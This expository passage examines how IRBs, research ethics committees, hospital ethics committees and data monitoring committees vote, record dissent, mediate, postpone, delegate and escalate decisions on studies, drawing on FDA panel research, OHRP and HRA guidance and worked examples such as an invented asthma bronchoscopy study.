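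The finding about unanimity is better supported than the finding about quality, and it gives IRBs some reason to have members vote simultaneously. The effect could be weaker in IRB meetings, where discussion may have less time to broaden. An FDA committee usually spends a whole day on one product, while a British REC aims to review three or four new applications in a meeting.

In a show of hands, members vote at nearly the same time, but a hesitant member can still see how others are voting before raising a hand. Paper slips or an electronic poll would prevent that with almost no extra effort or expense. Members could still explain their votes afterwards, as members of FDA advisory committees do.

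### Who votes against the majority

Maisel-Campbell and colleagues studied which members of the device panels did not vote with the majority, whether they opposed it or abstained. Between January 2011 and June 2016, panel members cast 521 votes on whether to recommend a device: 361 in favor, 123 against and 37 abstentions. The researchers recorded each member's profession, sex, experience on the panels and number of words spoken.

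Members who were confident of only a device's safety or only its effectiveness had about seven times the odds of departing from the majority, compared with members who held the same view on both points. This doubt was the strongest predictor of dissent. Members who spoke more were also more likely to dissent. Their odds rose by nearly 4 percent for every extra 100 words, or roughly 45 percent for every extra 1,000.

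Dissenters on these panels may have spoken more because a member who disagrees with everyone else has more to explain and will probably face more questions, so recruiting talkative people would not necessarily produce more dissent. Abstainers also spoke more than the members who voted for approval, so abstaining was not generally a sign of boredom or poor preparation. An IRB chair who sees two abstentions should perhaps ask what is troubling those members before moving on.

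Experts who were neither physicians nor biostatisticians had more than twice physicians' odds of voting against approval, and members who had attended more meetings were also more likely to do so. The researchers also conclude that nonphysicians and experienced panelists are likely to vote against the majority, but neither trait clearly predicted disagreement with the majority once the researchers accounted for doubt and talkativeness. The two outcomes are easy to confuse because 43 of the 49 panels favored approval, so a vote against approval was usually also a vote against the majority.

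Women spoke about 187 fewer words than men on average, after adjusting for profession, but were just as likely to disagree with the majority. Someone judging from the discussion alone would have underestimated how much women disagreed. A formal vote gives a quiet member's objection the same weight as a talkative member's, which is a reason to hold one even when members seem to agree.

### What the minutes must show

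Federal rules require an IRB's minutes to contain enough detail to show five things:

1. Who attended the meeting.
2. What actions the board took.
3. How many members voted for, voted against and abstained on each action.
4. Why the board required changes to a study or disapproved it.
5. What members said about each controverted issue, in summary, and how they resolved it.

Regulators have cited boards for minutes that describe a vote only as "passed unanimously." The phrase omits the vote count, so an inspector cannot tell from the minutes how many members voted, abstained, or were absent. On a 15-member board, it could describe 15 votes in favor, eight in favor with seven members absent, or 14 in favor with one unrecorded abstention. It could also describe six votes in favor after two members had left, in which case the board had no quorum and the approval was invalid.

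FDA guidance gives "For = 14, Opposed = 0, Abstained = 1" as an acceptable way to record a vote at a meeting of 15 members. If one member has a conflict of interest, the minutes should name that member, give the reason for the recusal and show 14 people voting. The totals then match the attendance list, and a reader can check the quorum and the majority.

OHRP's *Draft Guidance on Minutes of Institutional Review Board Meetings* (2015) stated that minutes should be detailed enough for regulators to determine whether a board had complied with the rules. The final version puts more weight on informing people who were not at the meeting, including investigators, institutional officials, regulators and absent members. An inspector needs the vote count, while an investigator whose study was sent back needs to know the board's reasons.

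The requirement to summarize controverted issues in the minutes is meant to preserve the argument among members. FDA guidance defines these as issues that cause controversy and dispute among the members during a meeting. Members may settle such an issue by further discussion, by asking the investigator or sponsor for clarification, or by a vote, and the minutes must record the outcome. Some research is controversial by nature, such as an emergency study that will enroll some patients without their consent. When a board reviews such a study, the minutes must summarize the discussion even if the members agreed easily.

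The regulators acknowledge that many boards struggle with how much to write. They do not expect a transcript, but a recording cannot replace written minutes. A later reader would learn almost nothing from "The board discussed the risks and resolved its concerns." A more useful entry might read: "Three members thought a second lumbar puncture exposed healthy volunteers to too much risk for the knowledge it would add. The others considered the risk acceptable because the researchers will use an experienced operator and stop after one failed attempt. The board approved the study by seven votes to three." The next board to review a similar study can learn from these three sentences why the majority accepted the risk and under what conditions.

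Such entries would also help boards remember their own precedents more accurately. If the minutes record only the winning argument, later members may mistake a 7–3 decision for a settled principle.

### Naming dissenters

American boards do not have to record how each member voted. In Britain, under version 7.7 of the standard operating procedures for research ethics committees, staff were to present the minutes as the outcome of a collective discussion, without attributing statements to individuals. If a member wished to dissent formally, the minutes gave that member's name and reasons, but the opinion letter to the applicant did not mention the dissent. FDA advisory committees are the most open of the three because each member states and explains their vote in a public meeting.

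Recording each member's vote by name, rather than only the totals, shows whether dissent comes from many members or from one. Suppose a ten-member board approves 12 studies in a year, each by nine votes to one. The dissenter may have been a different member almost every time, which would suggest a healthy range of concerns, or the same member all 12 times. A member who dissents every time might be stubborn, or might be the only one who reads the protocols closely, and a chair would want to know which. Recording names also makes members answerable for their votes, which gives them a reason to think their objections through.

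Signing a dissent is risky mainly for members with something to lose. The resident who reviewed senior faculty members' protocols was already taking a risk by speaking in the meeting. A signed dissent would have kept the disagreement on record after people had forgotten the discussion. US institutions must keep the minutes for at least three years after a study ends, and FDA guidance says investigators may be among those who read them. British minutes are confidential, but freedom of information law can still apply to them.

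About three-quarters of the FDA committees' votes after 2007 were not unanimous, which shows that experts will dissent on the public record. This does not establish that naming members is harmless, since they had to state their votes openly both before and after the switch. They are also in an easier position than most IRB members, because an outside cardiologist who votes against a company's drug does not usually work in the same department as the people who developed it.

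Readers can still identify dissenters whose names are left out of the record of a vote. The regulators recommend that minutes begin with each member's full name and role. If the board has one statistician, and the minutes report a 9–1 vote and an objection to the sample size, most readers will guess that the statistician objected. A secretary can reduce this risk by leaving out technical details that identify the dissenter, but those details may be what makes the objection useful.

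The British arrangement is a sensible starting point for most boards. The minutes can always include the vote count and the minority's reasons, and name dissenters only if they ask to be named. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts, also publishes minority views without names. A board could also have its staff keep a separate record of votes by name and report once a year on whether the same people always lose. The board would need to decide in advance who may see that record, because giving a department head access would defeat the purpose of leaving names out of the minutes.

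## Consensus, mediation or a vote on moral questions

Some bioethicists think committees should not vote on moral disputes. Autumn Fiester argued this in a 2011 article about hospital ethics committees, after researchers found that some of them vote on what to recommend. The lawyer Nancy Dubler extended the argument to IRBs in *Deliberation and decisions in the IRB process* (2013). Both prefer mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties find an outcome they can all accept, without ruling on who is right.

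### Fiester's argument

Fiester is concerned with what she calls aporetic cases, from the Greek for a state of perplexity. In these cases people can justify opposing positions with moral reasons, and not merely from self-interest. Her argument, as her abstract and Dubler's quotations present it, runs roughly as follows:

1. When members disagree about such a case, their disagreement is a sign that the right answer is uncertain.
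2. They disagree because moral considerations clash, or because they differ about which consideration should prevail.
3. Nobody has the moral knowledge or expertise to rank these considerations, and a majority doesn't acquire it by being larger.
4. A committee that votes ranks them anyway, so it claims an authority it lacks.
5. A mediator needs no ranking, because people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why.
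6. The committee should therefore mediate.

The argument does not cover disputes of fact, such as whether an investigator met a deadline. Fiester also objects, for the same reason, when a committee or a lone consultant recommends one side's position without a vote. In *The Failure of the Consult Model* (2007), Fiester had already proposed replacing consultation with mediation.

A teaching case in the *Ethics Committee Handbook* (Flanigan, 2018) illustrates the fifth step. An elderly nursing home resident signed a directive refusing tube feeding. She now eats so slowly that aides often spend more than two hours feeding her, and her daughter agrees to a tube. One option is to insert the tube and reconsider after two to four weeks. The daughter could accept this because her mother would be fed, and a committee member who gives more weight to the directive might accept it because the tube could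 come out. They would not have to agree on how much the directive should count.

But the resident would receive at least two weeks of a treatment she had refused in writing. If her refusal was informed, the compromise wrongs her, even though everyone in the room accepts it. Flanigan tells committee members to treat the patient's interests as paramount. A mediator who follows that advice has already ranked those interests above the other considerations.

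Fiester's fourth step is also open to doubt. A committee can vote on what to do without declaring that the losing side's values matter less. And if both positions are morally justified, then so is whichever one the majority chooses. Fiester could answer that the majority still wrongs the outvoted members by overriding their convictions only because it has more votes. That is a serious complaint, but it concerns how members treat one another, and the patient may care more about the outcome.

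Committees would also have to recognize when a case is aporetic. A member who thinks a study exploits poor people will rarely concede that its supporters have an equally good moral argument, so members could also disagree about whether the case is one they may vote on.

### Dubler's two cases

Dubler served on the IRB of Montefiore Medical Center, where she regularly argued against voting on contentious matters but never persuaded the board to stop. She illustrates her position with a real study and an invented one.

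In the real study, researchers wanted to test a synthetic growth hormone in children. It had the same molecular structure as human growth hormone but avoided the risk of spreading Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease. Each child would receive weekly injections for two years, but the injections would contain the hormone in only one of those years. Doctors could already prescribe the synthetic version, but it was very expensive and insurers often refused to pay.

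Supporters argued that FDA approval would lead insurers to cover the hormone, and that poor children in the trial would get treatment their families could not afford. Opponents objected to giving those children about 50 placebo injections each over a year. They added that no parent who could afford the hormone would enroll a child. The IRB voted to approve the trial despite vociferous objections. Dubler says the vote decided the matter but did nothing to reconcile the opposing claims.

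Dubler thinks voting also discourages the "horse trading" that might improve a protocol. The members could have asked for a shorter placebo period or free hormone for every child afterwards. Those changes would have reduced the burden on the children, but the trial would still have attracted mainly families who could not afford the drug. She does not report whether anyone proposed a compromise, so it is hard to tell whether mediation would have won over the objectors.

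Dubler invented the other study for a law school class. In it, researchers propose to scar African American volunteers to test treatments for scarring, although some scars might be permanent. Supporters in the class pointed out that doctors knew little about the problem and had few effective treatments. Opponents thought the Tuskegee study and earlier experiments on prisoners with Retin-A, a skin drug, were reason enough to reject it. Trying to reach consensus clarified the issues, and the class then adjourned the discussion until members of the affected community could take part.

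The students were right to notice that they had been arguing on behalf of people they had not consulted, but they had no sponsor waiting for an answer. A real board could also have voted to defer the study so that it could hear from guests. It would still have to decide afterward, and the guests might disagree among themselves.

Some of Dubler's criticism applies mainly to *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual of parliamentary procedure. Under such rules, she says, members can declare a line of reasoning out of order, and bored members can push for a vote. But a board can vote without adopting these rules. The FDA's advisory committees had broader discussions after the agency changed how they voted, so voting need not cut an argument short.

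Dubler also writes that the federal regulations provide no process for resolving disputes over a protocol. They do require a majority vote for approval, so an American IRB can mediate before it votes but cannot approve a study by mediation alone.

### Deadlines and vetoes

Hospital committees often have little time to mediate because decisions such as whether to keep a patient on a ventilator can't wait long. Hoffmann and Tarzian, in *The role and legal status of health care ethics committees*, quote critics of pure facilitation who argue that people ask for a consultation because "a real decision will be made" and they want advice about it.

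The physician David Seres (2016), in *Consequences for Patients and Their Loved Ones When Physicians Refuse to Participate*, favors mediation and other ways of building consensus, but acknowledges that they quite often fail. Law or hospital policy may then specify who decides. In Maryland, for example, Hoffmann and Tarzian report that the ethics committee may decide when relatives with equal legal standing disagree about ending life support for a patient who cannot make the decision. If the committee's members also disagree, they need a way to reach a decision.

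Mediation also depends on people's willingness to take part. Seres discusses a fictional case in which intensive care doctors think a 17-year-old with advanced cancer should receive comfort care, but her oncologist wants to keep treating her. He is close to her parents, who donate to his department, and he refuses to meet the ethics committee. Seres recommends that a committee member who already knows him approach him privately. Meanwhile, the treatment continues, as he wanted. Fiester argues that mediation evens out differences in power, but someone who gains from delay has little reason to negotiate.

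A rule that requires consensus lets any one member block a study. Suppose that each member of a 10-person board has a 5 percent chance of finding a study unacceptable, and that the members' objections are independent. The chance that at least one member blocks the study is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Under majority rule, five members would have to object, which would happen less than once in 10,000 studies. Real objections tend to cluster, so the difference would be smaller in practice. A larger board that requires consensus would still block more studies than a smaller one with equally strict members.

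A consensus rule favors whoever prefers what happens when the committee cannot agree. A study does not start if the IRB is deadlocked, so the rule can protect research subjects from a dangerous study. When a hospital committee is deadlocked, the patient's current treatment usually continues, so the rule can also keep a dying patient on a treatment that most of the committee opposes.

### The authority of agreement

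Members who don't want to hold everyone up may drop objections they still believe in. Under a consensus rule, a lone objector must either block the decision or appear to accept it. In a vote, the same member can lose 9–1, and the minutes will show that someone disagreed. Flanigan's handbook says that hospital committee members who cannot in conscience accept the majority's recommendation can write a minority report. It adds that doctors and families may find it enlightening to learn that the committee could not agree.

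The philosopher Jonathan Moreno, who wrote about moral consensus in bioethics in the 1980s and 1990s, asked what gives a committee's agreement moral authority. Agreement alone is not enough, because a group can agree out of shared interest or a shared mistake. Hoffmann and Tarzian cite critics who think hospital ethics committees have too many health care staff and tend to protect the institution. If a committee of hospital employees agrees that the hospital acted properly, a family has little reason to be reassured. Agreement counts for more when the members began with very different views, had the same information and could disagree without suffering for it.

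The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that majority voting respects people who disagree, because it gives each person's view equal weight and does not require anyone to pretend to have been persuaded. He was writing mainly about legislatures, whose members answer to voters. IRB members are not elected, and the people who will bear a study's risks have no vote on it. His argument therefore gives more support to the view that voting is fair to IRB members than to the view that it is fair to research subjects.

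*Democratizing the hospital* argues more broadly for democratic deliberation in bioethics. It presents deliberation as an imperfect way for ethicists to get guidance and share responsibility for moral advice. This supports wider participation, but a committee that deliberates democratically could still decide by either consensus or a vote.

### What hospital committees do

Hoffmann and Tarzian describe four ways a hospital ethics committee can handle a case. In a case conference, the committee hears everyone and compares the options without recommending one. In the consultation model, it acts as an expert and recommends a specific course. A quasi-judicial committee also makes a recommendation but emphasizes due process more. In the mediation model, the committee helps the parties reach their own agreement. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, the field's professional association,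 has endorsed facilitation, but scholars and practitioners still disagree about which model works best.

Most American hospitals do not convene the full ethics committee for each case. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of a random sample of 600 general hospitals, conducted in 2017 and 2018, with a 77 percent response rate. It repeated many questions from a survey that Fox, Myers and Pearlman conducted in 1999–2000 and published in 2007. The person most involved in ethics consultation at each hospital answered for the service, so the figures are insiders' estimates.

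| | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **How the hospital generally handles cases (% of hospitals)** | | |
| Small team | 68 | 65 |
| Full committee | 23 | 16 |
| Individual consultant | 9 | 19 |
| **Result of the consultation (% of cases)** | | |
| One best course of action | 46 | 46 |
| A range of acceptable actions | 41 | 50 |
| No specific recommendation | 13 | 4 |

In both surveys, a typical case involved about four people. Lone consultants handled about 46 percent of cases at major teaching hospitals in 2018. Physicians and nurses made up nearly half of the people doing consultations across all hospitals, while lay people made up about 4 percent. In most cases, then, a few health care workers handle the matter, so the disagreements among a large and varied committee never arise.

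A service that offers a range of acceptable actions partly meets Fiester's objection. It rules out what it considers wrong and leaves the patient, family and doctors to choose among the rest. But the share of services that made some kind of recommendation in every case rose from 65 percent in 2000 to 74 percent by 2018. Fox and colleagues did not count mediation separately in these results, so a mediated agreement could fall into any of the three categories.

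Other answers suggest that full mediation is not routine. Only 46 percent of services often or always held group meetings that included the family, and only 31 percent held ones that included the patient. Some patients are too ill to attend, and 70 percent of services often or always spoke to patients or relatives individually. Individual conversations can help a mediator, but they don't let a family answer the doctors directly. *Clinical Ethics Support for Healthcare Personnel*, a literature review, similarly describes a British survey in which patients and families had less access to case consultation than clinical staff did.

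Many services would also struggle to become good at mediation. Half of American services handled three cases or fewer in the year before the later survey. About 41 percent of the people doing consultations had learned the work without formal, direct supervision, and only 8 percent had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics.

Fiester objected to voting because she was responding to services that do it, but it is unclear how many do. None of the 46 items that Fox and colleagues compared across the two surveys was about voting. In *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021) complained of an "astonishing lack of evidence" about ethics consultation in general, including how often consultants give recommendations and why. Support for mediation over voting therefore comes mostly from argument and individual cases.

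### What data monitoring committees do

A data monitoring committee reviews the results of a clinical trial while it is under way. The sponsor appoints the members, who alone see the interim results and advise whether to continue, change or stop the trial. They must make value judgments as well as interpret statistics. Stopping early may spare participants an inferior treatment but leave doctors less certain how to treat future patients. One company's charter, which set out the committee's role, let members recommend ending a trial whenever it was "not ethical to continue" and left them to interpret that phrase.

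*The Data Monitoring Committee* (Wittes, Fleming and colleagues, 2023) argues that members should act as a single body and reach recommendations by consensus, without a vote. A practical reason to avoid a vote is that a sponsor who receives a 3–2 recommendation to stop a profitable trial may be tempted to side with the minority. But a sponsor who hears only the agreed recommendation may not learn how uncertain the members were.

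In practice, committees follow different rules. Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined 13 charters in *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*. Five called for consensus but allowed a vote if members could not reach it, and three relied on voting. Four others had no information on how to decide, according to the results section, although according to the discussion only two gave no guidance on disagreement. One of the five consensus charters also let the committee bring in an outside consultant to help resolve a dispute.

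The sample is small and unlikely to be representative. Eckstein and colleagues first contacted the researchers who wrote 18 articles on Covid-19 trials and obtained four charters. They got one more from another investigator, three from court records and five from the published supplements to other trials.

The mixed rules also reflect ambiguous advice. In 2005 the DAMOCLES Study Group, which drew up a model charter, recommended consensus where possible and voting "only as a way of reaching consensus" after a full discussion. A vote can show how far apart the members are, and a member who sees that everyone else disagrees may accept the majority's view. But if two of five members still think the trial is harming people after the vote, the group has not reached a consensus.

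A fallback matters here because the trial usually continues while its monitors argue. If 20 patients enroll each week, a three-week deadlock over stopping means 60 more people enter a trial that some monitors consider unsafe.

### When each method is defensible

Mediation makes most sense when the proposal can change. The growth hormone trial was a promising candidate because researchers could have altered the placebo year, the number of injections and the treatment offered afterwards. Mediation is less suitable when the two sides disagree about whether the study should happen at all. The people affected, or someone who can speak for them, should take part. The mediator should also exclude certain protections from negotiation, such as a patient's informed refusal or the legal requirements for consent, because the other parties have no right to bargain them away.

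A body that only advises can reasonably aim for consensus without a vote, as long as it is allowed to report that it didn't reach one. A hospital committee can tell a doctor and family that its members are divided and explain why, and the people with authority over the treatment can still decide. Members should be able to record a dissent without having to block the recommendation.

Requiring consensus is harder to justify for a committee whose decisions are binding, because a deadlock affects other people. The rule is easiest to defend when doing nothing is clearly safer and the harm from a wrong approval would be severe. An IRB might require consensus for a study that could permanently injure healthy volunteers, if delaying the study would harm no one. The rule would be hard to justify for a trial of a promising drug for dying patients, since one member could delay access for all of them.

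A vote is defensible once members have heard the objections and tried changes that might address them, provided that every option respects the law and the rights of the people affected. The majority decides what the committee will do, and the minority does not have to concede that it was wrong. A chair who wants to try mediation first should set the date of the vote before mediation begins, while nobody yet knows which side would benefit from more time.

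## Postponing a decision or delegating it

A board that is still divided after discussion can postpone the decision until the researchers change the study or supply more information. It can also delegate the open question to its chair, a few members or an employee. Both options can keep the board from rejecting a good study, but they can also let it avoid a disagreement it should settle.

In an invented example, researchers want to pay 40 adults with mild asthma $1,200 each to inhale an allergen and undergo two bronchoscopies, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the lungs to collect cells. The volunteers will get no medical benefit, and the protocol does not give the rate of serious breathing trouble after a second bronchoscopy. On a nine-member board, four members are ready to approve the study. Three say they cannot judge it without the missing rate. The other two object to paying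 people to take such a risk, whatever the rate is. A motion to approve would fail by four votes to five.

### Conditional approval in the United States

An American board can approve a study before the researchers have finished changing it. OHRP's *Approval of Research with Conditions* (2010) allows this if the board can make every finding that the Common Rule requires, assuming the researchers will meet the board's conditions. Someone then checks the changes without the study returning to a meeting. If the board cannot make every required finding, it must disapprove or postpone the study, and a postponed study needs approval at a later full meeting.

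OHRP accepts four kinds of condition:

- confirmation of something the board has assumed about the study, such as that it excludes children
- an additional document, such as a certificate of ethics training
- a change to the protocol or consent form in exact words
- a more substantial change, if the board clearly states what the change must achieve

The same concern can lead a board to postpone a decision or to delegate it, depending on how the board words its request. Suppose members fear that a study drug will cause bleeding. If they ask whether the researchers will exclude people who have recently taken aspirin, they have to postpone, because they need the answer to assess the risk. If they tell the researchers to exclude anyone who has taken aspirin in the past 14 days, they can approve the study that day and have an administrator check the new wording. OHRP gives a similar example about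 consent: a board that asks when patients will give consent has to wait for the reply, but a board that requires researchers to seek consent at least a week before surgery can approve the study without waiting.

Some of a board's requests to researchers cannot be made conditions of approval. For example, if researchers want to give a placebo to seriously ill people who could have had an existing treatment, the board has to read their justification before it knows whether it agrees.

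Writing a condition can also help a divided board find out whether its members want the same thing. All nine may want "better safeguards" for the asthma study, then discover that three mean overnight observation and two mean a much smaller payment.

The board chooses who checks the changes, and that person need not be a member. An administrator can confirm that the researchers moved a sentence about a $500 payment out of the "Benefits" section of a consent form. Checking a plan for following up patients' heart tests requires someone like a cardiologist. If the checker and the researcher disagree about whether a change is good enough, OHRP recommends that they consult the chair or send the matter back to the full board.

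A board can also approve only the part of a study that it agrees on. In one of OHRP's examples, researchers want to enroll people aged 12 to 65 but provide too little information about the children and pregnant women among them. The board lets the researchers start with adults who are not pregnant and postpones its decision on the rest. The approved part must be scientifically valid even if the rest never goes ahead. The asthma board could allow one bronchoscopy and postpone its decision on the second, if the cells from one would be enough to answer a worthwhile research question.

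### Provisional opinions in Britain

British committees can delegate more of a decision than American boards can. In version 7.7 of its procedures, which applied until April 2026, the UK Health Departments' Research Ethics Service told committees not to attach conditions to an approval if the changes would need further ethical consideration. The committee gave a provisional opinion instead, and the chair or a subcommittee could normally consider the researchers' reply without another full meeting. An American board that could not yet make the findings needed for approval would have to meet again.

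In *The approvals process for non-CTIMPs*, which covers studies other than trials of medicines, the Health Research Authority (HRA) now gives the sponsor 60 days to answer a request for further information and the committee 10 days to decide after receiving a complete answer. If the sponsor neither answers nor obtains an extension, the committee gives an unfavourable opinion. The earlier version 7.7 treated a failure to answer as a withdrawal.

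Committees have usually given a provisional opinion at first review. In *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?*, Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues (2016) examined 1,442 applications to 24 committees in England and Wales, from May to November of 2012 and 2013. The committees approved 28 percent at first review, with or without conditions, and gave provisional opinions on 64 percent. In 2015, full committees approved 5 percent without additional conditions and 19 percent with them, and gave provisional opinions on 71 percent.

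British committees approved 99.9 percent of the applications that received a provisional opinion in 2015, after researchers revised them. This suggests that the committees rarely used provisional opinions as polite refusals, although the figure appears to leave out researchers who gave up without sending a revision.

Many of the requests were small. One committee gave a provisional opinion because the patient information sheet needed rewriting "in a less Americanised format" and the consent form lacked a standard clause. Dixon-Woods and colleagues examined the letters and minutes for 210 applications and found that nearly two-thirds of the requested revisions concerned documents. The researchers suggest that committees may list faults partly to show that they have been diligent.

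The study also tested a remedy by giving six of the committees an ethics officer, an experienced reviewer who looked for problems before the meeting and tried to agree on solutions with the applicant. These committees approved 33 percent of applications at first review before and after the change. In the other 18, the rate fell from 29 to 26 percent, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The officers failed to speak to the applicant before the meeting in 31 of the 100 cases with full records, so the study did not fully test the idea.

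These figures show that committees often postponed decisions for reasons that had little to do with values, but they do not show how often a split among members led to a provisional opinion. The habit may persist. Auditors who reviewed 21 committees between April and September 2026 still made recommendations about the use of approval with conditions, according to HRA (2026).

### Chair's action and subcommittees

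Delegation saves time because committees meet infrequently. Under the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document*, each British committee holds 10 full meetings a year, so waiting for the next one can add a month or more. Between meetings, the chair can decide on the committee's behalf, which is called chair's action. The committee can also appoint a subcommittee of named members or let staff settle the final opinion.

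Under Version 7.7, staff could approve simple corrections, while the chair or vice-chair was to review technical information and anything likely to require judgment. A subcommittee was to discuss any significant questions of judgment. The chair remained accountable for the opinion even when staff or the lead reviewer had checked the reply.

A chair who is left to make the final decision may decide something that the committee did not. Suppose a British committee reviews the asthma study, asks the researchers to "justify the payment" and leaves its chair to judge the reply. The researchers explain that the money covers 30 hours of each volunteer's time. The chair finds this reasonable and approves the study. The committee never decided whether it was acceptable to pay people to take the risk, and a chair who shared the two members' objection might have rejected the same reply.

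The committee could prevent this by deciding at the meeting what would make the payment acceptable, and asking the chair only to check whether the reply meets that standard. If members cannot agree on a standard, they should send the reply to a subcommittee that includes at least one objector, or back to the full committee. *Request for Further Information (RFI) and Ethics Review Form (ERF) recommendations* (2025), advice for members in England and Wales, recommends that the chair end each discussion by stating the decision, summarizing the requests and naming who will review the reply. Members can then object to the choice of reviewer before the meeting moves on.

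### Outside referees

A British committee can also seek advice from a referee, who has no vote. Version 7.7 allowed this when a question lay beyond the members' expertise or when the committee was "unable to agree". The referee could be a specialist in a disease, research methods or ethics, or could represent patients or a community.

If a committee wanted advice after a meeting, it gave a provisional opinion and wrote to the referee, preferably within five working days. The referee had another 10 days to reply. A subcommittee then considered the advice, but the final opinion was still the committee's. The current policy also keeps referees out of the decision. It lets committees consult them on any part of a study that bears on its ethics, but it doesn't list disagreement as a separate reason for consulting them.

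Referees are most useful when members disagree about facts. A lung specialist can find earlier bronchoscopy studies, report how often volunteers had serious complications, and say whether those volunteers resembled the ones in the asthma study. A second specialist could check the answer.

An outside specialist's knowledge, like that of the medical experts on the board, does not extend to how much risk is acceptable. If the specialist calls the risk acceptable, that is one more opinion alongside the nine the board already had.

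An ethicist may help more, for example by pointing out that a member's objection would also rule out studies that the member has approved. A patient can describe how volunteers see the payment. Members may then change their minds, but they can also accept all of this and still disagree. Ethicists disagree with one another too, so the choice of referee may in effect decide the outcome. Under version 7.7, the chair or staff chose the referee if the committee had not done so at the meeting.

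Before seeking advice, a chair can ask the divided members what answer would change their votes. The three undecided members of the asthma board could name a rate of serious breathing trouble that would settle theirs. The two who object to the payment could not, so the lung specialist's advice would not help resolve their objection.

### Objections that postponement can hide

Postponing a decision makes sense when the board is waiting for something that could change votes, such as a missing fact, a safer design or the views of people the study would affect. Dubler's class adjourned its discussion of the scarring study for this reason. Postponement is much harder to defend when members have already made up their minds.

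A board that dislikes a study but does not want to reject it can keep asking for more information or changes. The researchers may run out of money or patience and abandon the study without the board ever voting against it. Postponing also lets an American board avoid sending the investigator the written reasons that a disapproval requires. It is hard to measure how often boards refuse by delay, because a board trying to hide a refusal would not record it as one.

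Version 7.7 made repeated postponement harder in Britain. Once a committee had requested further information, it could insist on a complete answer but could not raise new concerns. An American board could adopt the same rule, with an exception for risks discovered later.

Members can also ask for minor edits when their real objection is to the study itself. A member who thinks the asthma study exploits poor people might ask for a shorter consent form, a clearer calendar and a different word for "compensation". Even if the researchers made all three changes, the member would still vote against the study. The many requests for document changes in the British letters do not show that this is common, since most of them may have been only about the documents.

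Vague requests make it hard for researchers to tell the difference. The 2025 advice cites "Sample size of 20-100? Needs justification" as an unclear point, because the applicant cannot know whether the committee thinks the sample is too small or too large. It tells members to explain why there is an ethical issue, what needs to change and how the applicant should respond. A member who has to write down why a shorter consent form matters may realize that their concern is about something else.

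Researchers also need to hear serious objections while they can still discuss them. Applicants told HRA (2023) they were surprised by how many queries arrived by letter after the meeting instead of being raised during it. HRA responded with a workbook in which it tells chairs to raise significant questions at the meeting and leave smaller changes for the letter.

### The asthma study by both routes

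If the asthma board postpones its decision, its letter should ask for the rate of serious breathing trouble after a second bronchoscopy and for the studies behind that figure. Suppose the researchers reply that earlier studies recorded three serious reactions in 1,200 procedures, or one in 400. At a meeting five weeks after the first, the three undecided members find this risk acceptable, and the board approves the study seven to two.

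The board could have moved faster by approving the study with conditions and delegating the job of checking that the researchers met them. At the first meeting, the three undecided members might have agreed to support the study if the researchers excluded anyone with reduced lung function, kept every volunteer in the hospital overnight and canceled the second procedure for anyone who wheezed after the first. The board could then have approved it by the same seven votes to two. An administrator would have checked the new wording, a lung specialist would have checked the emergency plan, and the study might have started within two weeks.

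To take the faster route, those three members would have to believe that the safeguards made the risk reasonable even without the missing rate, because OHRP does not let a board leave that finding to the person who checks the changes. If the rate later turned out to be one in 50, they might wish they had waited.

The two members who object to the payment lose by either route, and the minutes can record their reasons. If five members had objected, neither the rate nor the safeguards would have produced a majority, and another round of questions would only have delayed the researchers. A board in that position should disapprove the study and tell the researchers that the payment is the reason, so that they can contest the decision or redesign the study.

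## Escalation to a higher body

Researchers may want someone else to decide on a study that a board has refused. A board may also need help with a study that it considers worthwhile but has no power to approve. Routes to a higher body differ in who can use them and what the second decision can change.

| Route | Who can start it | Who decides | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One US reviewer to the full IRB | The reviewer | The full board | The board can approve or refuse the study |
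| US IRB to its institution's officials | The officials | The officials | They can block an approved study but cannot approve a refused one |
| US IRB to HHS, for some research on children | The board or its institution | The secretary of HHS or a delegate | HHS can allow a study that the board could not approve |
| British REC to another REC | The applicant | The second committee | A refusal can become an approval |
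| Danish regional committee to the national committee | The investigator and sponsor together, or another party to the case | The national committee | It decides the case again |
| Canadian board to an appeal committee | The researcher | The appeal committee | A refusal can become an approval |
| Hospital to a court | Usually the family or the hospital | A judge | Treatment can continue or stop |

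### From one reviewer to the full board

In expedited review, the chair or an experienced member of an American board reviews certain low-risk studies, or minor changes to already approved studies, alone and without a board meeting. Under OHRP's *Guidance on Expedited Review Procedures*, this reviewer can approve a study, require changes or refer it to the full board, but cannot disapprove it. The University of Missouri–Kansas City's policy, *Expedited Review*, requires a reviewer who would have refused a study to send it to the full board, and allows the reviewer to send any other study that seems to need a meeting.

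A lone reviewer conducting an expedited review can approve a study but cannot reject it. This rule protects researchers from one person's dislike of their work more than it protects subjects from one person's leniency. It is tolerable mainly because these studies carry little risk. Boards must also keep all their members informed of expedited approvals, so another member may notice a mistaken one afterwards.

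Some institutions assign expedited review to a subcommittee. Methodist University's *Expedited Review* lets any member of the subcommittee object to expedited treatment. The UK Health Departments' Research Ethics Service likewise lets a subcommittee that handles simpler applications give no opinion and refer a study to the full committee. At this level, one doubtful member can get a study a fuller review, with little downside beyond the wait for the next meeting.

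### Officials above the board

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an American institution's officials can disapprove a study that its IRB has approved, even unanimously, for example because they fear a lawsuit. But they cannot approve a study that the IRB has not approved, even if it would bring in a $5 million grant.

An institution gains money and prestige when research goes ahead, so the pressure it is most likely to feel is to approve a study, and the rule guards against that. However, the rule doesn't stop university officials from pressuring members before a vote.

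It also means that no one else at the institution can reverse the board's refusal. The investigator can respond to the board's reasons or redesign the study, but the same board will decide again.

### Federal review of research on children

Some studies on children can go higher. An IRB can approve research on children in three situations:

1. The study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than children ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
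2. The risk is greater, but the study may directly benefit the children who take part.
3. The study offers them no direct benefit and the risk is only a minor increase over minimal, but the research is likely to yield vital knowledge about a disorder or condition that they have.

Healthy children often serve as a comparison group. They usually have no relevant condition and gain no medical benefit, so a board can include them only if the risk is minimal. The board may have the power to approve a slightly riskier procedure for a sick child but not for a healthy one.

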